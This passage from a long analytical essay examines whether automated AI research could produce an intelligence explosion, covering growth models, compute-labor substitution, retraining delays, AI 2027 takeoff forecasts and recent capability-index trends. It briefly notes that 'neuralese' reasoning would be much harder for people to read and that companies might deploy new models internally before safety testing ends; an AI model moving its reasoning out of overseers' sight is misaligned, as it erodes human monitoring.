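If this integral is finite, the curve has a vertical asymptote, meaning that $A$ grows without limit as a particular date approaches. In Davidson and Houlden's equation without a ceiling, any $r$ above 1 produces an asymptote. At their median values, with software initially doubling every 11 days, it would arrive after about 11 months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity like this to become infinite. An asymptote therefore means that some factor the model omits must limit growth before that date.

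Growth can also be faster than exponential without an asymptote. If $f(A) = A \log A$, the integral is infinite, and

$$A(t) = A_0^{\,e^t}$$

If $A$ starts at 10, it reaches about 520 after one unit of time, 25 million after two and $10^{20}$ after three, but it remains finite at every date. Such growth is rare among continuous equations, and falls in a narrow range between ordinary exponential growth and growth that becomes infinite at a finite date.

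Faster-than-exponential growth without an asymptote stops being rare once improvement comes in steps. An AI system has to develop its successor, and somebody has to train that successor before it can contribute. Suppose that each turn of this loop takes a month and adds $A^2$ to $A$. Starting from 2, $A$ becomes 6, then 42, then 1,806, and after four months more than 3 million. The continuous version of the same rule reaches infinity in half a month. With a fixed time per turn, the stepped version never reaches infinity, however large the steps are, because only a finite number of turns fit before any date and each adds a finite amount.

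The generation time therefore has to approach zero, and quickly enough that infinitely many turns fit into a finite period. If $T_n$ is the length of turn $n$ and $\Delta A_n$ is the improvement it brings, Ord proves that growth has an asymptote exactly when

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} T_n < \infty \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \Delta A_n = \infty$$

Turns of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on meet the first condition, because they never add up to more than two years. Turns of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on do not, because their sum grows without limit. The second condition is much easier to meet, since a fixed improvement on each turn is enough, but even very large improvements can't make up for turns that shorten too slowly.

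The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a loop in 1985. If AI researchers run on the computers they are improving, and the first doubling of computer speed takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on, until speed becomes infinite after four years. The flaw is that designing and making a faster chip takes some minimum time.

Ord thinks software loops will hit a similar floor. Rewriting the scaffolding around a model can take seconds, but repeating that without changing the model would soon stop helping. Suppose the first generation takes three months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. With no floor, infinitely many generations would fit into 30 months. If none can be shorter than a week, the shortening ends after about 28 months. If each generation after that still improves AI by the same factor, growth becomes exponential,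 at a far higher rate than before the loop began, until it approaches some ceiling.

This makes $r$ less decisive than it is in the growth equation. A value above 1 measured today is evidence that growth will accelerate for a while, but whether growth has an asymptote depends on how the loop behaves at every later level. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an asymptote without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. He suggests that governments might require companies to report their generation times.

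An architecture that trains faster would shorten only the training part of each generation. If research takes one month and training takes three, a tenfold cut in training time reduces the generation time from 4 months to 1.3, so generations arrive about three times as often. To produce an asymptote, later improvements would have to keep shortening both parts towards zero. Progress could still be extremely fast if generation time had a minimum. If each generation took a week and doubled the level of software, software would improve about a thousandfold every ten weeks.

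## Limits from computing power, experiments and training time

Premise 4 is that computing power, experiments and training time would not hold the loop back. Davidson and Houlden's growth equation assumes that extra research labor can partly make up for a fixed stock of chips. But machine learning research relies on experiments, and a huge number of AI researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting for results.

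### How well labor can replace compute

The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose researchers become 10% more expensive relative to compute. If a company responds by using 10% more compute per researcher, $\sigma$ is about 1. It is higher if compute per researcher rises by more than 10%, and close to 0 if the company needs the two in nearly fixed proportions.

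Tom Davidson applies the standard formula to AI research in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). With labor $L$, compute for experiments $C$ and equal weights, research input is

$$R = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}C^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

At $\sigma = 1$ the formula becomes $\sqrt{LC}$, the version in Davidson and Houlden's median case. They started with 900 times as much labor. If $L$ rises from 1 to 900 while $C$ stays at 1, and $\sigma$ is 0.5, then $\rho$ is $-1$ and

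$$R = \frac{1}{\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{900} + \tfrac{1}{2}} \approx 2$$

The labor term has almost vanished, so even infinitely many researchers could only double research input.

| $\sigma$ | Research input with 900 times the labor | Limit with unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | About 300 times | None |
| 1 | 30 times | None |
| 0.83 | 10 times | 32 times |
| 0.7 | 4.5 times | 5 times |
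| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.1 | 1.08 times | 1.08 times |

The automated researchers still increase research input tenfold if labor and compute substitute for each other moderately well (an elasticity of substitution of 0.83), but by only 8% if each is nearly useless without the other (an elasticity of 0.1).

Whitfill and Wu worked out what this means for the feedback loop. In the notation of Davidson and Houlden's equation, $\lambda$ is the penalty for duplicated work, $\alpha$ is the weight of labor and $\beta$ is how fast ideas get harder to find. Software growth then becomes explosive if

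- $\lambda > \beta$, when $\sigma$ is above 1
- $\lambda\alpha > \beta$, when $\sigma$ is exactly 1
- $\beta < 0$, when $\sigma$ is below 1.

Davidson and Houlden's median values ($\lambda = 0.6$, $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.25$) easily meet the first condition and narrowly meet the second. The third requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves, in which case human researchers could cause an explosion without help from AI. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible. But these are conditions for growth that keeps accelerating. At a $\sigma$ of 0.83, progress could still become many times faster before the limit mattered.

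### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu then tried to estimate $\sigma$ from the behavior of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a company chooses the cheapest mix of inputs, then

$$\ln\frac{C}{L} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{p} + \text{constant}$$

where $w$ is the wage and $p$ the price of compute. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and got a $\sigma$ of 2.58. If that is right, labor replaces compute easily.

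Their second version replaces compute with the number of experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models. It gave a $\sigma$ of $-0.10$. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In this version, adding researchers doesn't help unless the company can also run more of these large experiments.

An invented example shows how the same history can give both answers. Suppose wages double, compute becomes ten times cheaper, and companies end up using 400 times as much compute per researcher. Labor has become 20 times as expensive relative to compute, so $\sigma$ is $\ln 400/\ln 20$, or 2. But suppose the largest training runs have also grown 1,000-fold. A full-size experiment then costs 100 times as much as before, or 50 times as much relative to wages, and the number of such experiments per researcher falls by a factor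 of 2.5. Measured this way, $\sigma$ is $\ln 2.5/\ln 50$, or about 0.23. Which answer is right depends on whether research needs experiments that grow along with the largest models, and we can't determine that from the companies' spending.

The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. Because the second version controls for training compute, it measures little more than how staff numbers changed with prices. The assumed ratio may also be far off. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that OpenAI spent about 90% of its 2024 research and development compute on experiments and 10% on final training runs. Calculating compute prices differently also lowers the first result from 2.58 to 0.89, which is on the other side of the threshold.

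In the 2026 paper, Whitfill, Wu and their coauthors call the pair's earlier findings inconclusive and give no new estimate of $\sigma$. They suggest that companies assign teams random amounts of labor and compute. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Even without a hard limit, compute could matter more than Davidson and Houlden assume. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, set $\sigma$ to 1 but give compute a weight of two-thirds, based on its share of research spending. This leaves labor a weight of one-third, which divides their estimates of $r$, the returns to software research, by three. The figure for language models falls from 1.9 to about 0.6. If Davidson and Houlden gave labor a weight of one-third instead of one-half and changed nothing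 else, their median $r$ would fall from 1.2 to 0.8.

Cunningham and colleagues also roughly estimated the strength of the whole loop as it works today. They calculate that a one-point rise on Epoch AI's capability index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for progress to sustain its own acceleration. The actual figure has been about 9% since the launch of coding agents. It has been rising, but it could fall again if labor became abundant and compute did not.

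### What past inventions cost

The original transformer took very little compute to invent. Peter Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, added up the compute used in the experiments behind 36 pretraining innovations that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had used (*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, 2025). He estimates that training all the models in the transformer paper took $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, on a machine with eight chips. One modern H100 chip at 40% utilization could do that in a little over a day.

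Barnett then asked which innovations researchers could still have developed under a cap on compute. A cap on total computation at the amount used to train GPT-2 would have blocked about half of them, and so would a cap on hardware at eight H100s. Nine of the 36 needed almost no computation in total, because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics or to divide it among chips. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware for short tests. ZeRO, a method for spreading a model over many chips, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s, for example.

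These figures favor premise 4, with two qualifications. Barnett counted only the experiments in the paper that introduced each idea, which leaves out failed attempts, earlier work and later tests at scale. Also, among innovations that used substantial computation, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year, and if that trend continues, the median will reach $10^{24}$ FLOP in 2028. With $10^{26}$ FLOP, researchers could run 2.5 million sets of experiments like the transformer paper's, but only 100 at the 2028 median. They may be using more compute because they have it, so the trend doesn't show how much they need.

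### When a small test gives the wrong answer

Inventing an architecture takes fewer resources than finding out how good it is. If its advantage grows with compute, a small test can miss that advantage or even make the architecture look worse than existing ones.

The earlier hypothetical design overtakes the transformer at $10^{20}$ FLOP. A test at $10^{22}$ FLOP will show its sixfold advantage, and a company with $10^{26}$ FLOP for experiments can run 10,000 such tests. If another design's advantage grew at the same rate but it overtook the transformer only at $10^{24}$ FLOP, it would need six times as much compute as the transformer in the same test. Its advantage would become clear only at about $10^{25}$ FLOP, and the company could run only ten tests of that size. Nine hundred times as many researchers would propose far more designs, but the company could still run only ten of these tests.

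Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, concludes that the largest algorithmic advances, chiefly the transformer and its derivatives, needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. His team tested several innovations on a model with about 165 million parameters. Three that help at every scale gave a combined gain of about 3.5 times, while others that large models use gave little benefit or made the small model worse.

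The transformer is a poor example of an architecture whose advantage appears only at large scale. Its first experiments needed little computing power, and Gundlach and colleagues measured a nearly eightfold advantage over the LSTM in tiny models. Small tests revealed the gain, though not how large it would become. Josephson's main example, multi-query attention, is also a poor fit, because a test of training loss would miss much of its value at any model size. It saves memory, which matters mostly when large models generate text. That leaves no clear historical case of a major architecture that lost to its predecessor in small tests but won in large ones, although researchers may have discarded such designs without knowing it.

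### From a design to a working model

Many software improvements can start from an existing model. A company can fine-tune it, give it better tools or continue its reinforcement learning. But a new architecture usually needs new parameters and therefore a new training run, which can take three months or more for a leading model.

In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson concludes that retraining would slow a software explosion but not stop it, because more efficient algorithms can also shorten later training runs. In his simulations, if the first run lasted 100 days, an explosion took about three times as long as it would without retraining. If the first run lasted 30 days, it took twice as long. Unless he used very extreme values, the explosion lasted more than ten months with a 100-day first run and more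 than seven months with a 30-day one. If training time cannot fall below some minimum, Ord's theorem also implies that growth cannot reach infinity by a finite date.

A more efficient architecture lets a company shorten training, but only by giving up some of the capability that a longer run would add. With a tenfold gain in training efficiency, the company could match its current model after nine days instead of three months, or train for the full three months and get a much better one.

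The new model also needs fast low-level code. A design that requires a fifth as many operations as a transformer, but keeps the chips only 10% busy instead of 40%, is just 1.25 times as fast. Better code may close the gap in chip use, and AI agents are already good at writing it. Sometimes the design itself has to change, as Mamba's did in its second version. A design that current chips can't run efficiently would have to wait for new ones.

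After pretraining, the company has to repeat the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, though it can reuse its tasks and scoring programs. Safety test results from the old model don't carry over either, and some methods for inspecting a transformer's internal workings may not apply to a different mechanism. But a company in a hurry could shorten this delay by using the new model for AI research before it finishes testing. Chan and colleagues point out that companies use such systems internally first, and that current reporting rules don't adequately cover that use.

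### The case for an early stall

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who wrote the compute study) make the skeptical argument in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They accept that a software explosion would be about as likely as not if research effort were the only input. But they think research also needs experimental data, and that a fixed stock of chips would soon limit the supply of that data.

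Erdil and Barnett offer three pieces of evidence. Among the fields of software that researchers have studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. Programmers have also automated much of their own work over the decades, first with better software libraries and then with language models, but research has not sped up dramatically. Finally, economists have estimated an elasticity of substitution ($\sigma$) of 0.7 between labor and capital in American manufacturing. Erdil and Barnett say that a value this low would end a software explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold.

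In the formula, a value of 0.7 means that unlimited labor makes research at most about five times as fast. The speed-up would be short-lived, because progress slows as ideas get harder to find.

Erdil and Barnett acknowledge that none of this evidence is strong. Fast growth in compute and fast software progress could occur together for other reasons, including gains that appear only at scale. Partial automation is also weak evidence about full automation, because people still had to do the remaining tasks. And a factory is a doubtful model for a research laboratory. Erdil and Barnett can't rule out a $\sigma$ of 1 or more, but they think a software explosion should be considered unlikely until there is better evidence.

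### Getting more from the same chips

Davidson replies that the manufacturing estimates come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied by only about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by factors of thousands. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because companies learn to reorganize around whichever input is plentiful. And the factory data show the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the company's best. These are good reasons to distrust 0.7, but they aren't enough to produce a better estimate.

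His most concrete evidence about smaller experiments is that algorithmic progress did not slow down over the past decade, even though researchers could run fewer and fewer experiments near the size of the largest training runs. Those runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s, which may be enough to reveal gains that depend on scale. And if Gundlach and colleagues are right, some of the algorithmic progress came from larger training runs and would stop if the supply of chips stopped growing.

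Choosing experiments better would also help. If one experiment in 100 leads to an improvement and better judgment raises that to one in 20, the same compute yields five times as many improvements. Anthropic's tests of research judgment suggest that models are getting better at this, but mostly in cases where the human researcher had chosen badly. Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* reports that someone whose team uses Anthropic's Mythos model thought its taste in research was better than any earlier model's but still "not as good as your average researcher". The gains from better judgment are also limited, because the success rate can't exceed 100%.

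Researchers already use scaling laws to predict the performance of large models from small ones, but they have made at least one serious mistake. The 2020 scaling law that led companies to train models on too little text was wrong partly because it was based on small models, as Gundlach and colleagues note. A new architecture would be even harder to predict, because nobody would have seen large versions of it. Whitfill and Wu point out that if researchers can learn as much from an experiment a thousandth of full size, they can run 1,000 times as many, but this fixed advantage doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. To change them, AI systems would have to keep getting better at extrapolating, so that ever smaller experiments were enough.

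There is good evidence that trained weights can be reused, but mostly for improvements that don't change the architecture, such as the low-compute techniques Davidson and colleagues surveyed. A hybrid could probably reuse the layers it shares with an older transformer. A design with nothing in common could still learn from text the old model wrote, but would have to learn its parameters from scratch.

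If Byrnes is right that a brain-like paradigm would need very little compute, most of these limits disappear. Nobody has built such a system. The transformer's first experiments needed little compute, but a leading transformer still takes an enormous training run, so those experiments are not evidence for the kind of system Byrnes describes.

Davidson guesses that $\sigma$ lies between about 0.83 and 1. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that, despite compute limits, effective training compute could rise 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. He thinks the limits would probably matter late in the process, although at 900 times the labor, the two ends of his range for $\sigma$ already give results that differ by a factor of three.

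In practice, the stock of chips is growing. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If $\sigma$ were 0.5 and labor were already abundant, research input would also grow about 2.6-fold. AI research could then keep speeding up as long as the supply of chips grew fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

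## What forecasts and capability trends show

A forecast that capable AI will arrive in 2030 does not predict whether it will then take six months or twenty years to go far beyond human ability. Only forecasts of that later period are directly relevant to an intelligence explosion, and they are much rarer than forecasts of arrival dates.

Subtracting one median arrival date from another doesn't give the speed either. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who helped write the AI 2027 scenario, gave a median date of 2032 for AI that can replace all of a leading company's programmers and 2035 for AI that beats top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. But his median for the time between the two was only about 1.25 years. To see how this can happen, suppose there are three equally likely futures. AI replaces the programmers in 2028 and beats the experts in 2029 in the first,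 2032 and 2042 in the second, and 2034 and 2035 in the third. The median dates are 2032 and 2035, three years apart, but the gaps are one, ten and one years, so the median gap is one year.

### AI 2027's one-year takeoff

AI 2027, published in April 2025, describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that automates its own research during 2027. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) provides the numbers for the scenario's takeoff. It assumes that a superhuman coder exists by March 2027, meaning an AI that can do the best human programmer's job faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies. It estimates how long the company would then take to reach superintelligence with no increase in training compute.

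For each stage, the forecasters estimate how long people alone would need to reach the next one with the same chips, and how many times faster the research would go with AI.

| Stage reached | Human-only time to the next stage | 80% interval | Speed of research with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 4 years | 1.5 to 10 years | 5 times |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 19 years | 2.3 to 380 years | 25 times |
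| Superintelligent AI researcher | 95 years | 2.4 to 1,000,000 years | 250 times |
| Superintelligence | | | 2,000 times |

The four-year figure applies only if the first superhuman coder is not already a superhuman researcher, and the forecast gives a 15% chance that it will be.

If a stage needs $H$ years of human work, and the speed rises smoothly from $m_0$ to $m_1$ as the work proceeds, it takes

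$$t = H\,\frac{1/m_0 - 1/m_1}{\ln(m_1/m_0)}$$

The three stages then last about 5, 4 and 2 months, so 118 years of human research fit into less than a year. Kokotajlo and Lifland's own simulation, which allows for uncertainty in every number, has a median of about one year. Its 80% interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

Most of these inputs are judgments. Lifland calls the human-only times the weakest part of the method, because it is hard even to know how to ask about them.

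In this forecast, automated coding starts the takeoff and any new architecture comes later. Architecture matters mainly as a possible obstacle. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 30% chance that getting from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher requires solving a scientific problem, for example because the existing architecture and reinforcement learning method need too much data. They guess that people would take about five years to solve it. By the formula above, a company with superhuman coders would take about six months.

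### The architectural step in the story

The scenario includes an architectural breakthrough. In March 2027, thousands of copies of an AI called Agent-2 help OpenBrain develop "neuralese recurrence and memory", along with a better way for a model to learn from its own best work.

A transformer's computation runs from its lowest layer to its highest. What the highest layers work out can reach the lowest layers only through the token the model writes, so a chain of reasoning with more steps than the model has layers must pass through written text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most

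$$\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 16.6 \text{ bits}$$

For each token of text, a model computes an internal vector of several thousand numbers. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each holds 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as many as the token itself. Neuralese feeds that vector back into the model's early layers, so the model can continue a line of thought without writing it down. The memory works similarly, storing vectors instead of notes in English. People would find these vectors much harder to read than written reasoning.

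Capacity is not the same as useful information, however, as the large Mamba models' errors with phone books showed.

Neuralese also brings back the main disadvantage of LSTMs, which is that they must process tokens one after another during training. A transformer training on existing text can predict every token in a sentence at once because it already has all the earlier tokens. With neuralese, the model has to compute the vector for one token before it can process the next. AI 2027 suggests this is why leading companies had not adopted the idea, which researchers at Meta had tried in 2024. It forecasts a better trade-off by April 2027, because techniques will have improved and post-training will make up a larger share of training.

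Even in the story, the feedback loop starts before the breakthrough. Agent-2 has already tripled the pace of algorithmic progress when OpenBrain adopts neuralese. Its successor, Agent-3, which has both breakthroughs and runs as 200,000 copies, raises the speedup to fourfold. AI 2027 also allows that neuralese may never work out, in which case models might learn to reason in efficient artificial languages instead. So the scenario includes a version of premise 2, in which AI helps find a better architecture, but its takeoff does not depend on premise 1.

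Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, later described the same order of events in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). He thinks scaled-up versions of current systems could plausibly automate nearly all AI research, and that new paradigms would start to appear soon after research sped up.

### Earlier arrival, slower takeoff

Lifland has since acknowledged an error in the model that AI 2027 used for arrival dates. In the model, doubling researchers' productivity with AI made software efficiency grow twice as fast from then on, as if ideas never got harder to find. The takeoff forecast doesn't have this error, because its estimates of how long each stage would take humans without AI increase from one stage to the next.

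The group's new model, released in December 2025, has a slower median takeoff for a different reason. It focuses on research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. Each tenfold gain in software efficiency improves the AI's taste, which makes every experiment more valuable, but the next tenfold gain requires more accumulated research. Progress accelerates through taste alone if this benefit outweighs the extra research required, much as a loop accelerates when $r$ is above 1. AI Futures Project estimated the benefit from how quickly AI had moved through the human range in other fields, and its estimate was lower than AI 2027 had implied.

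In AI 2027's median case, each doubling of the research speed-up took about 0.7 times as long as the one before, compared with 1.2 times as long in the new model's median case. If the first doubling takes three months, ten doublings take less than ten months at the old ratio and about six and a half years at the new one. In 38% of the new model's simulations, each doubling is still faster than the last, and in 17% the doublings shorten at least as quickly as in AI 2027. This comparison leaves out growing compute and better coding, which would also speed up progress.

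After adjusting for factors outside the model, Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow automated coding within a year, and 60% within three years. In his interview with AXRP, he put the median gap at two years and the 80th percentile at ten years or a bit more. These are the group's most relevant forecasts for this question, and they allow for either an explosive takeoff or one that takes a decade.

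The trend toward later arrival dates reversed in 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made the dates slightly earlier again but forecast a slower takeoff, because the model now included the time needed to train each new system. It also estimated that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the pace in AI 2027. That is a respectable record for the scenario so far, but it covers the years before the takeoff, so it doesn't test the one-year figure.

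### What panels have been asked

Outside forecasters mostly predict when advanced AI will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports forecasts of when AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (a person with an outstanding record in forecasting contests) said 2047. Superforecasters gave a median probability of 80% that it would happen this century, so someone who held both median views would put the chance of it happening by 2047 at 40%.

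The late medians suggest that most panelists do not expect a software explosion in the early 2030s, since anyone who did would presumably expect this milestone soon afterwards. But the medians don't show how fast panelists think progress would be once AI could do AI research. Someone who expects slow progress up to 2050 can give the same answer as someone who expects an abrupt takeoff in 2049.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes another set of questions, on the feedback mechanism, which covered AI research and development, technology companies' valuations and hiring, and the construction of large data centers. Some of these are indirect signs at best, since valuations and construction can rise without any feedback from AI to AI research.

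The wording of an earlier question to the same panel caused a more serious problem. Participants read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, with no option to reject all three, and in effect predicted what share of panelists would choose each. Their answers are therefore not probabilities of the scenarios themselves. A forecaster who is 90% sure that progress will be moderate, but expects a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, should answer 25% for rapid. After critics pointed this out, the Forecasting Research Institute revised both its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

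METR (2025) asked a more relevant question in a pilot survey with the same institute. It asked 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters how likely progress was to become more than three times as fast if AI matched top researchers by 2027. Because the forecasters were told to assume AI would reach that level, their answers concern only how much progress would then speed up. But eighteen people are too few for a reliable median, and progress could become three times as fast and then stay at that rate rather than keep accelerating. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes a workshop where experts disagreed about how likely extreme scenarios were, but it still calls automated AI research a potential source of "major strategic surprise".

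None of these questions mentions architecture. Metaculus and Manifold have separate questions about whether transformers will keep their lead, but those don't cover how the speed of progress would change if transformers lost it.

### Reasoning models as a test case

AI progress has already sped up once in recent years, probably not because of a new architecture. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale. In data up to September 1, 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, up from 6 points a year before that.

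The two fitted lines also allow a rough comparison between the jump and the faster rate. In September 2024, the line for reasoning models was about 5 points above the older one, or about nine months of progress at the old pace. If the older line had continued, the gap would have grown to about 20 points two years later. So about three-quarters of the extra progress came from the faster rate.

Finding a break like this is hard because a more flexible curve will always fit past data at least as well as a straight line. In its April report, Epoch AI therefore compared eight curves by how well they predicted the performance of later models. For the capabilities index, it fitted each curve to data up to June 2024, measured the errors over the following six months, then added one more data point and repeated this. It also checked whether removing any single observation would change which curve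 predicted best. The candidates included one straight line for all models, separate lines for reasoning and other models, an exponential, and a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date.

The separate lines did best overall on three of the four measures, but they had an advantage because someone had already sorted the models into the two groups. A forecaster in early 2024 would not have known that reasoning models were coming, so the separate lines describe the break well but could not have predicted it.

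The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and companies have not focused their reinforcement learning on that kind of task. The other three measures focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Progress may have sped up much less on work that is hard to check. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which could also be too little to reveal a real acceleration.

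The cause is also uncertain, because the changes that came with reasoning models all arrived within a few months of one another. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI dated the break to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, and found that progress on the index was 90% faster afterwards. The analysis also used METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. On that measure, it found a 40% acceleration in October 2024. Because the estimated date shifts by months depending on the measure and method, it can't be used to determine which change was responsible.

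None of these changes needed a new architecture, so progress can more than double in speed without one. The new trend has also been a straight line, which is a reason not to treat a break in the trend as a sign of an explosion. Kokotajlo suggested in December 2025 that the faster pace came from rapid growth in reinforcement learning, and that it would slow once reinforcement learning took up most of training compute. There was little sign of a slowdown by summer 2026.

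### The jump to Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. Until then, Anthropic's models had followed a straight line on its own version of the capabilities index, which it calculates partly from internal benchmarks. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that the size of the acceleration depends heavily on where the new line starts. The rate rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, by a factor of 1.86, if the line starts at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4, by a factor of 4.28, if it starts at Opus 4.6.

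The "eight months" comes from multiplying two months by 4.28. The scores on Anthropic's graph give a lower figure of about six months, which is how long the rise from about 153 to 161 would normally have taken. Two models so close together aren't enough to estimate the slope precisely. If the 8-point gain were off by 3 points in either direction, the acceleration could be anywhere from 1.9 to 4.2 times.

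Mythos Preview's jump nearly disappears on Epoch's public scale. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, cites an outside estimate of about 161 for the model, roughly 1.5 points above Epoch's trend line and well within the margin of error. But a commenter on the article pointed out that this estimate was converted from Anthropic's own scores, so it is not independent of Anthropic's result. Todd suspects that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks than Epoch's, in which case Mythos Preview may have been further ahead on the skills that matter for automating research.

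He considers four explanations:

- **Chance or catching up.** One model is a single data point, and Anthropic had been behind other companies on the index.
- **An unusually large training run.** Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times as large. Anthropic could not keep increasing compute at that rate.
- **General agentic skills.** A model that learns to plan and correct its errors over several weeks of work may be able to do the same over several months, in which case the acceleration would continue.
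- **AI-assisted research.** Anthropic's researchers may have become so productive that progress tripled in speed.

Todd finds the first two most plausible. Greenblatt also favored larger or better pretraining and guessed that Mythos Preview had taken about $10^{27}$ FLOP. Kaplan later said that public estimates of compute for Claude models are usually too high, which makes Greenblatt's number doubtful, though this model could be an exception.

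The case against AI-assisted research as the cause of the gains is fairly strong. Anthropic interviewed the people responsible for the advances and attributed the gains it could identify to human work, without significant help from the AI models of the time. It did not publish the details but shared more of them with external reviewers. Estimates of how researcher productivity affects progress also support this case. Greenblatt estimates that making researchers 4 times as productive would speed up overall progress 1.75-fold, while Anthropic thinks that even doubling the pace of progress would require making them about 40 times as productive. If progress grows as a power of productivity, the two estimates imply exponents of 0.40 and 0.19. A threefold acceleration would then require researchers to be about 15 times as productive by Greenblatt's estimate, or about 350 times by Anthropic's. Anthropic's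 staff put the median productivity benefit of Opus 4.6 at 2 times, well below either figure.

Todd's four explanations don't include a new architecture, but the public evidence can't rule one out. Anthropic said the advance was too sensitive to publish, and a human discovery could be a better architecture, a better training method or better data.

### What later models did to the trend

Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days after the Mythos announcement, was back on Anthropic's old trend line. This is only weak evidence against a lasting acceleration, because Anthropic would have developed much of Opus 4.7 before Mythos Preview could help.

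Models released over the following months are more informative. The table compares their scores on Epoch AI's index with the trend line that Epoch fitted to record-setting models up to June 2026.

| Model | Release | Score | Trend line on that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 | 154.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | 157.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 |
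| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 163.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 163.7 |

Anthropic went from about 4 points below the trend to slightly above it, which is consistent with catching up. Progress at the frontier as a whole did not speed up. No model in the data had beaten Fable 5 by the end of August, when the trend line had reached 165. A lasting threefold acceleration from April would have added about 14 points by then, but the best score rose by much less.

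The trend could have changed after these data end. They don't cover October, when Anthropic was found to be developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. One company can also speed up without changing the industry's trend.

Time horizons would have been a useful second check, but the longest task in METR's set takes 30 hours, which is too short to measure what the models can now do. From the same jump in Anthropic's scores, Forecasting AI Futures inferred that Mythos Preview could do 87-hour tasks half the time, while Todd inferred about 40 hours.

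One exceptional model can also distort a forecast. Anthropic's staff surveys put the speed-up from AI coding tools at 1.25 times and, seven months later, at 4 times. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* extrapolates the part of the speed-up above 1, which grew from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Correcting for Mythos Preview being ahead of trend lengthens the doubling time to 3.5 months, and Kokotajlo uses 5 months. He starts from a true current speed-up of 2 times and expects automated coding at about 20 times, so the part above 1 must double 4.2 times. That takes 8 months at the uncorrected rate, 15 at the corrected rate and 21 at Kokotajlo's.

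### How to read the next jump

A higher benchmark score could come from a new architecture, more compute, better data or research done by AI, so researchers could not identify the cause from the score alone. Other observations could help them separate the effect of the architecture from the rest.

| Observation | Explanation it favors | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| The new design wins with the same data, training method and compute | Architecture | Weaker tuning of the old design |
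| Its advantage widens in larger training runs | Architecture with a scale-dependent gain | A training recipe that scales better, as the Chinchilla rule did |
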